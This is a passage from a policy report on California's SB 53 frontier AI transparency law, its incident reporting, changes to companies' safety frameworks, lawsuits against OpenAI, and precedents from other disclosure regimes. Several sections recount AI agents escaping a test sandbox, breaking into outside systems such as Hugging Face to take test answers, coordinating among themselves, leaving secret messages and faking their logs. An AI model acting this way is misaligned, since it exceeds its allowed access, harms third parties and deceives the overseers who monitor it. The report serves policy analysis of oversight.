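- lenient rate = S / M = 30 percent.

The difference, 34 percent, is the share of changes that companies partly announced, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether a vague announcement counts. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict count, companies did not announce 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings.

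These figures should be read with some caution. A model from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote more of the documents than any other company. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries one by one and changed 60 codes. Of these, 46 moved from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate and left the strict rate unchanged. No second person coded the documents independently. When Zhu had the model repeat the work three times, the runs agreed fairly well on which changes companies had announced, scoring 0.76 to 0.80 on the harder cases, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests the model is consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time. The figures also depend on how finely the coder divides a framework. A company that describes its changes in general terms will be counted as leaving out more of them if the coder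 splits one commitment into three.

The criticism of the statute is better supported than any exact percentage. SB 53 requires a company to publish the new version of its safety framework and a justification, but not a list of what changed. A company can therefore comply with a paragraph of honest reasons and leave readers to find the differences themselves. Readers can do that only if they have the old text, and Zhu had to get fourteen files from the Internet Archive.

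A redline would solve most of this with little effort. Zhu tested one on Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained 61 commitments and five material changes. The redline marked all five changes. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed two on the strict count.

### Reports that only the state can read

Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page on the act, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. A report can be very short. According to the act's text on Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved.

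The page gives no figures on what the Office has received, and as of early December 2026 the state does not appear to have released any elsewhere. The first anonymised summary of incidents is due by 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, the attorney general will also begin releasing anonymised annual reports drawn from whistleblowers' disclosures.

Even legislators seem to know little about compliance. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Companies may well be complying, and her remark shows only that the chair of a committee responsible for the subject could not tell seven months after the law took effect.

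Outside readers probably lose the most from not seeing the internal-use summaries. A developer on the default three-month schedule could have filed three by now, in a year when the most serious known incident involved a model that its developer had not released. But the act asks for a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum for how often or how well a company must assess. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that such a duty gives a company a reason to assess less, because it has nothing to report if it has not done an assessment. They also find it odd that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing these summaries, since the federal government would often be best able to act on them.

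### How the break-ins became public

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to the company's blog post, quoted in Fortune (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

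The company had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test. The agents also coordinated, with about 1,200 finding an improvised message board and about 700 joining the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

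OpenAI's disclosure prompted others. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that her company had then searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. No model had escaped from a sandbox. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside vendor running the tests had left a connection open. The real organisations also had names very similar to those of the invented targets. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Google also confirmed that month that its Gemini models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express.

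| Case | Who made it public | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, June to July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, according to Cal OES |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic, after searching its logs | No, according to Mission Local |
| Meta's AI enters an outside system | Meta, soon after OpenAI's disclosure | No, according to Mission Local |
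| OpenAI agents take over a German website, May | Reuters, in September | No, according to Mission Local |

Companies voluntarily disclosed important information, but mostly after events had made silence awkward. A victim made the first case public. Anthropic looked for its own cases only after a competitor had admitted one, and apparently would not otherwise have known about them. Journalists revealed OpenAI's May case, although the company had already published an account of the July attack. Some companies still deserve credit, since nobody outside Anthropic could have found its three cases by reading its logs.

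### Why the reporting rule did not apply

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident apply only after serious harm. The remaining kind, deception, has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against each in July:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. They were unsure about this, because public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
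- The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought this was arguably true, since OpenAI had been testing for hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, given the limited financial damage and the absence of injuries.

Evidence for the first condition grew stronger after Snow testified. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on the attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks much like deception aimed at subverting monitoring. The Office does not seem to have changed its view, and it could still rely on the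 condition about catastrophic risk. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

That is a reasonable principle, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended a narrow definition at first. But the state learns little from a narrow definition if it excludes the first known case of unreleased models carrying out a cyberattack by themselves. Under this wording, companies must also give answers before an investigation. A company has 15 days after discovery to report, but the evidence about the faked logs took more than a month to reach the public. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and of failures in a company's safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would also give an agency power to adjust the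 list.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nobody can test that claim because the bill never took effect. New York and Illinois share California's definition, so their reporting duties will not fill the gap when they begin in January, although New York's new office could add requirements.

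If Cal OES reads the definition equally strictly in every case, its first summary could be nearly empty, which would reflect the definition more than the safety of the year's testing.

### What outside reviewers learned

The METR and Redwood report contained far more than any statutory filing would have, but OpenAI limited its scope. The reviewers could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. The public therefore learned how the agents had organised themselves, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in June or why testing continued. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the reviewers' work but said it hardly touched on the company's organisational failures.

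Other ways of getting that information have been slow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, and members of Congress had demanded records from OpenAI, with little success as of September.

Anthropic argued in a published risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) METR also reviewed this part of the report and published its assessment in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe; it gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

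METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, but with far less confidence. If the models are safe because they are weak, the conclusion could stop holding with the next model, and a legislator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one review of one section of one company's report, and it rests on METR's judgement, not on a calculation that others could repeat. Still, it is the clearest example so far of an informed outsider checking a developer's account of its own risk.

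Both reviews took place because the companies allowed them. Under SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have refused, and the public would have had only the companies' own accounts.

### Questions the record has and has not settled

In August 2024, eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. That objection no longer holds for cyberattacks and escapes from testing. Singer and colleagues count these among the risks that have become serious and documented in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent. The disclosures have not answered the objection for biological weapons, since none of the known incidents involved biology.

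The incident reports also contain details that could help someone write a rule. At OpenAI, the agents broke out through an unknown flaw, while at Anthropic, a vendor had left a way out. A requirement to isolate tests from the internet would therefore have been more certain to prevent the Anthropic cases than the OpenAI one. Guru also explained a drawback of such a rule, which is that some tests need an internet connection to resemble real use. Her company was working out how to monitor those tests before resuming them. Legislators could not have weighed these points before July because the companies had not published them.

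There is less evidence on which models to regulate. Guru told the committee that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and she asked whether California's computing threshold was in the right place. Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047. One model in one set of tests is not enough to establish where the threshold should be, and it is unclear from her remark how far below it the model was.

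Nobody can yet say how often such break-ins happen. Anthropic's three cases in about 141,000 logs amount to roughly one in 47,000, but most of those tests may have had no open connection that a model could misuse. A regulator would need the rate among tests that did have one, which could be far higher. Other companies have not published comparable figures. A court deciding whether a release was unreasonably risky would also lack a probability that might determine its decision.

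Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports Cal OES has received, how good the internal-use summaries are, or whether companies are following their frameworks. Singer and colleagues treat the main design choices as unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California still has to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. One of them has since joined Cal OES. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, came out in February, a month after the act took effect, which was too early to judge the act's results.

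The clearest sign of what has influenced policy so far is a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), issued on 18 November. In it, the governor's office justified its new proposals, including wider incident reporting, by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state had consulted Cal OES, so confidential filings may have helped to shape the proposals, but the cases that outsiders can trace came from companies, a victim and reporters. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Assembly members promised a "comprehensive" set of new bills at an October hearing on the results of SB 53. The first mandated official summary of incidents was not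 due for more than two months.

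## Whether publication changes what developers do

Disclosure could make frontier AI safer even if legislators never used it, since companies may behave better when outsiders can read about what they do. There is little evidence so far that this is happening. SB 53 has probably made companies publish more reliably, but several have weakened commitments that would have constrained them. When California sued a developer over dangerous testing, it relied on much older laws. Disclosure rules in other industries have sometimes changed conduct, though later research casts doubt on two of the most famous successes.

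### Who could hold a developer to what it publishes

A safety framework constrains a company only if someone reads it, finds a problem and can make the company pay for it.

| Who responds | What they can do | What this needs |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general | Sue over a broken promise or a false statement | A promise precise enough to break, proof of the breach, and a penalty that matters |
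| Customers and the public | Go elsewhere, or criticise the company until it changes | A way to compare companies, and customers who care about risks to other people |
| Investors | Sell their shares or demand better terms | Risks that would cost the company itself money |
| Employees | Object, resign or report a breach | Knowledge of the breach and protection from retaliation |
| Rivals | Match the best practice in the industry | A commercial reward for being safer |
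| Injured people | Sue for negligence, with the published documents as evidence | A victim, proof of what caused the harm, and a company able to pay |

Employees have already changed one company's conduct. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice within days. But the problem with those agreements was obvious, and OpenAI needed the goodwill of the researchers it hoped to hire. A poorly designed test for biological risk is much harder to turn into a scandal. SB 53's whistleblower section may not help much either, because the late amendments that Winshell described excluded most engineers.

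According to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on behalf of four nonprofits, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $500 billion caused a $2 trillion disaster, its owners would bear at most a quarter of the loss. Even perfectly informed investors would therefore put too low a price on the risk.

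A company may strengthen or weaken its safeguards in response to what its rivals do. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the risk had really changed, and would announce the adjustment. A company can use such a clause only if it knows what its rivals are doing, and mandatory publication gives it that information. Competitors may feel pressure to match strong published safeguards, but they can also use weak ones as an excuse to relax their own.

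Tort law lets people sue for compensation without any disclosure statute, but only after someone is hurt. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). SB 53 gives plaintiffs published documents to cite as evidence but does little else for them, since legislators gave up the bill's liability provisions, as Winshell reported.

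### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the dangers its tests revealed, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It still says it would delay development, roughly when it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

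Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that its higher safety levels required measures that no developer could carry out alone, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic changed its promise to pause. The act did not prevent the change, because a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons. It is unclear whether even this duty applied, because the promise was in Anthropic's older, voluntary policy, not in the Frontier Compliance Framework it had written to satisfy the act. If only the newer document counts as the statutory framework, Anthropic owed the state no explanation, though it gave one.

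The ban on misleading statements did bar Anthropic from quietly dropping the promise to pause while still advertising it. This has some value, because the public is better off when a company deletes a promise it no longer intends to keep. But the act could have made the promise binding only if Anthropic had put it in the statutory framework, left it there, and then broken it.

Anthropic's new policy added regular public risk reports, some of which outsiders review. METR's October assessment of one report was among the most informative documents of the year. Anthropic thus began to disclose more just as it loosened the constraint on its own development. Critics noticed immediately, but Anthropic does not appear to have restored the commitment.

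### Other changes to frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year, found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Some of the weakening came before SB 53. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to stop tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that protections no longer had to withstand certain sophisticated insiders. Companies have strengthened frameworks too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and set out how it would deal with models that might resist being shut down.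 None of these changes can be attributed to a law that was not yet in force, although companies may have written them with such a law in mind. Unannounced changes make the overall direction harder to follow.

SB 53 has probably had its clearest effect on how promptly developers publish their reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks. Either delay would now be a breach, since the report is due by the day of release. Nobody seems to have checked every release since January, but the deadline is easy for a company's lawyers to see and takes little effort to meet. Meeting it changes only how developers publish, not the rest of their conduct.

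### A complaint that OpenAI broke its framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category. The Midas Project said that the company did not appear to have added the safeguards before release, as Fortune (2026) reported.

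OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over a long period. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. State officials would neither confirm nor deny that they were investigating, according to Fortune.

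Disclosure let a small group with no access to the company find a possible breach within days by comparing two public documents. But to win a case, the attorney general would have to prove that the stricter reading was correct. In contract disputes, courts often resolve an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which here would be OpenAI. SB 53 contains no such rule, and judges tend to give defendants the benefit of the doubt when the state seeks a penalty. It is also hard to tell whether a company that explains an ambiguous promise only at the time of release is clarifying the promise or narrowing it. No penalty case over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December.

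### California's suit against OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face drew a much stronger response. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states, including Iowa, wrote to OpenAI to complain that it had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of his investigation. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta said that he was looking closely at Anthropic as well (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

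Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but does not cite SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

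OpenAI said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what it told them, and a company that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to accuse of deception. But OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Roughly two thirds of the known incidents had therefore stayed private until the state investigated. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California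 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this part of the suit as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation.

The older law may also be the more expensive one to break. It allows penalties of $2,500 per violation per defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But California courts can also count violations by how many times a misleading message reached people. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. SB 53 might still enter the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

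The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. This would constrain the company more than a fine. Bonta had already obtained safety concessions from OpenAI in October 2025 without any disclosure law. OpenAI needed to settle his investigation of its restructuring from a nonprofit, which gave him leverage because he could obstruct the restructuring. The terms ensured that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

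OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Publicity may have hastened these steps, but OpenAI's own infrastructure had just been broken into, so it had reasons to repair it even if nobody outside had known.

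### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking promises it chose to make. Suppose two developers both mean to have outside experts test every new model. One writes that it "will complete an outside test before each release", and the other writes that it "works with outside experts where appropriate". If both skip the test to meet a launch date, only the first has broken the law. A lawyer advising either company would prefer the second wording, and if enough companies take that advice, the law will make published promises vaguer.

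Small penalties do little to make companies keep their promises, and equally little to make those promises vaguer. Suppose the first company releases five models a year, has a 10 percent chance of skipping the test each time, and would face the maximum $1 million fine half the times it did. Its expected fines are 5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $250,000 a year. For a company with $600 million in revenue, that is about 0.04 percent, which is hardly worth rewriting a framework over. Lawyers probably worry more about a lawsuit's other consequences, such as handing over internal emails or giving injured people evidence for their own claims.

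American privacy law offers an older example of the same design. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the web host GeoCities of sharing personal information in ways that its privacy statement had ruled out. A California law in force since 2004 requires websites to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Nearly every company now has such a policy, but many are so broad that they are hard to breach, for example because they reserve the right to share data with "partners". It is hard to say how much of this vagueness the law caused, because companies that wanted to use the data had reason to write broadly anyway. The Commission eventually began to charge companies with unfair practices even where they had kept their promises, which meant it had to set a standard of its own.

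The evidence from AI is suggestive at best. Anthropic keeps its most ambitious commitments in a policy it treats as voluntary and puts a shorter list of legal undertakings in a separate document. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI benefited from an unclear sentence. Zhu found that three quarters of the material changes in framework revisions weakened or removed a commitment.

However, Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks full of undefined words such as "acceptable" before SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot have caused most of that vagueness. Many of the revisions that Zhu examined also came before 2026. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed competition and political inaction and did not mention the risk of a lawsuit, though a company might not volunteer that reason. Researchers could test whether the law rewards vagueness by rating how specific each commitment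 was before and after January 2026, and comparing companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue line with those below it. If it does, the larger companies' commitments should have become less specific relative to those of the smaller companies. With only twelve published frameworks, the result would be rough.

Speaking openly about AI's dangers raises the same problem. The nonprofits' suit, filed against five developers on 12 November, also uses the Unfair Competition Law. It quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". The companies that warned most openly have supplied the best evidence against themselves, and if the suit succeeds, other executives may say less.

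A legislature can limit the problem by specifying what every framework must contain, such as a measurable danger threshold, the test for whether a model has reached it, and the name of the person who can stop a release. A company could still set the threshold too high, but readers could see that it had.

### Toxic emissions after 1988

The most encouraging precedent for AI disclosure comes from pollution reporting. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American manufacturers to report how much they released of each of about 300 toxic chemicals. The rules covered plants that had at least ten employees and handled more than set amounts of the chemicals. The first reports came in during 1988, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.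 The law did not limit emissions, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45 percent over the following decade.

Investors seem to have reacted when the EPA first released its Toxics Release Inventory figures to the public in June 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, a small fraction of what most of them were worth but more than normal market movements would explain. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) followed the 40 firms whose shares had fallen most on the news and found that they went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Their managers may have been reacting to shareholders, or to local campaigners and journalists who were reading the same figures.

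However, some of the reported fall in emissions was not real. The law let plants estimate their releases, so a plant could report a lower number by changing its method. In *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller traced some of the largest reported cuts to changes in how plants classified their waste. Plants below certain thresholds also did not have to report at all, so a plant that dropped just under one appeared in the data to have eliminated its releases. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that concentrations of some chemicals had not fallen as much as the reports implied.

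Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so plants had to reduce some of these emissions anyway. Few researchers doubt that the inventory had some effect, but its size is uncertain, even though the EPA could check the reports against independent monitors, which have no equivalent for AI risk.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants had to display the card near the entrance, so diners saw the grade when deciding whether to eat there.

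*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) appeared to show that grading restaurants on hygiene made them safer. Inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Restaurants with an A gained about 5.7 percent in revenue, while those with a C lost about 1 percent. For years, advocates of disclosure cited the study as the best evidence that a simple label could protect people from harm.

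Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. When they added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, the effect on health disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high at the start and would have fallen even without grading. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

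The grades were also less reliable than they looked. Ho reported in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and that in New York a restaurant's score did little to predict its next one. An inspector may be tempted to overlook a fault when a single point would lose the restaurant its A, so published scores can improve without any change in the kitchen. Developers grade their own models, which gives them a stronger temptation to overlook faults.

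### When disclosure has worked

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), conclude that mandated disclosure usually fails and that legislators should largely stop relying on it. They argue that it requires too much of legislators, who must identify the information that matters, of companies, who must present it clearly, and of ordinary people, who must find it, understand it and use it well. People also face more disclosures than they can attend to. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers on software sellers' websites opened the licence agreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say legislators like disclosure because it appears to solve a problem at little cost to the budget and provokes little opposition.

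Their evidence is strongest on consumer paperwork, such as loan documents and medical consent forms. Frontier AI reports have expert readers, and a single specialist can influence a company if a newspaper reports her findings. The Midas Project needed only a few people. Having very few readers is therefore a weaker objection to system cards than to mortgage forms. Their point about legislators applies more directly to SB 53, which passed after a stricter bill had failed.

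Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil give a more hopeful account in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which compares more than a dozen disclosure policies. They found that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routines of both users and companies. Users must find the information relevant and be able to act on it when they make a decision. Companies must then notice the users' response and have reason to improve. Financial reporting met these conditions well, because investors and their advisers consult company accounts before they buy shares. Rules that made employers tell workers about dangerous chemicals did much worse, since workers often struggled to understand the documents and could not easily change jobs. The book also counted restaurant grades as a success, but the reanalysis twelve years later removed much of the basis for that judgment.

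Mortgage lending shows how much it matters whether the people who use published information have power over those who publish it. A 1975 federal law made banks publish where they lent money, and later amendments added the race of applicants. Community groups used the figures to show that banks were neglecting poor and minority neighbourhoods. Banks often responded, partly because regulators could consider their lending record when deciding whether to let them merge or open branches.

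A study of American mines comes closer to the kind of evidence that supporters of SB 53 need. Since 2010, listed companies that own mines have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although anyone could already find these records on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these mines with others whose owners did not have to file such reports. Safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent. Managers apparently acted because the records were now put before investors. However, federal inspectors had written the citations, and both citations and injuries are easy to count.

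Three conditions recur in these cases, and frontier AI meets them poorly.

| Condition | Where it held | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A measure that people can compare | Pounds of each chemical; injuries per mine | Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
| Users who can respond | Investors, diners, regulators deciding on bank mergers | Large customers, investors and officials can respond somewhat; most people at risk cannot |
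| Independent verification | Mine inspectors; air monitors for some pollutants | None required in California or New York; Illinois audits start in 2028 |

Outside groups have begun to compare developers. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, and Stelling and colleagues scored their safety frameworks, but both rely largely on what companies have written. Comparing how dangerous the models are would require developers to run the same tests under the same conditions, and those tests would have to change as models improve.

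Loss of control during testing might be easier to count. If every developer had to use the same definition to report how many times its models entered outside systems without permission, the totals would resemble a mine's injury record. The public knows about OpenAI's 80 incidents only because the state investigated, and has no comparable total for most of its rivals. But Anthropic found its cases only by searching its test logs, and a company that never searched would report zero and look safer. The figures would be of little use unless someone outside the company could check how thoroughly it had searched.

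## Whether transparency laws lead to approval regimes

No state or federal law in the United States requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. People disagree about whether disclosure laws make such an approval regime more likely. Some expect disclosure laws to lead to stricter ones. Others expect them to limit later regulation, because legislators will find it hard to pass stricter laws once companies and voters are used to the existing ones.

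The forecast that disclosure laws are a stepping stone to approval regimes depends on how those laws change the prospects for later bills. Suppose New York's new office hires thirty people to read incident reports. After two years they will know which developers test carelessly, and they will have a record of cases in which they had no power to act. Illinois's audit rule will create firms that audit developers and would gain from wider checks. Legislators who feared that any AI law would drive companies away will have seen one that did not. All of this makes the next bill easier to write and pass.

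Those who forecast a ceiling worry that a disclosure law will satisfy voters and take the pressure off politicians. They expect developers to organise their compliance staff around the existing duties and resist new ones. Developers would then ask Congress to adopt the same duties nationally and preempt anything stricter, which would turn the original minimum into a maximum.

Some people on opposing sides of this debate expect transparency laws to lead to heavier regulation. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, said it laid the ground for "legislative action in years to come", as IAPP reported. OpenAI warned California against a "CEQA of AI innovation", a modest duty that grows into a heavy one. Others expect these laws to stay limited, and they also disagree about whether that would be good. Critics fear that SB 53 will stay narrow, while the Reason Foundation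 supports it because it is narrow. Two people can therefore support the same disclosure law because one expects it to expand and the other expects it to stay narrow, and at least one of them is wrong.

### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

After the veto of SB 1047, New York came closer than any other state to a binding limit on releases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model that committed serious crimes by itself. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training and evaluation, so the ban would have applied to some models that were never released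 to the public.

Other parts of the bill were stricter than SB 53. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They also had to report any incident in which a model acted without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's definition excluded.

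Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a redline that replaced the whole bill with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection is partly fair, because a developer could not have known in advance what a court would call "unreasonable". But courts apply the same word to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and the governor did not replace it with a more precise limit.

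Lobbying may have mattered too. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of the redline, a super PAC funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking Bores. One person who had read the governor's changes guessed that the super PAC had scared her.

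City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislators restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, required developers to explain their precautions in detail, and created the new office. They lost the ban, along with a threshold based on computing cost that would have covered developers that spend heavily but earn little, including some Chinese ones.

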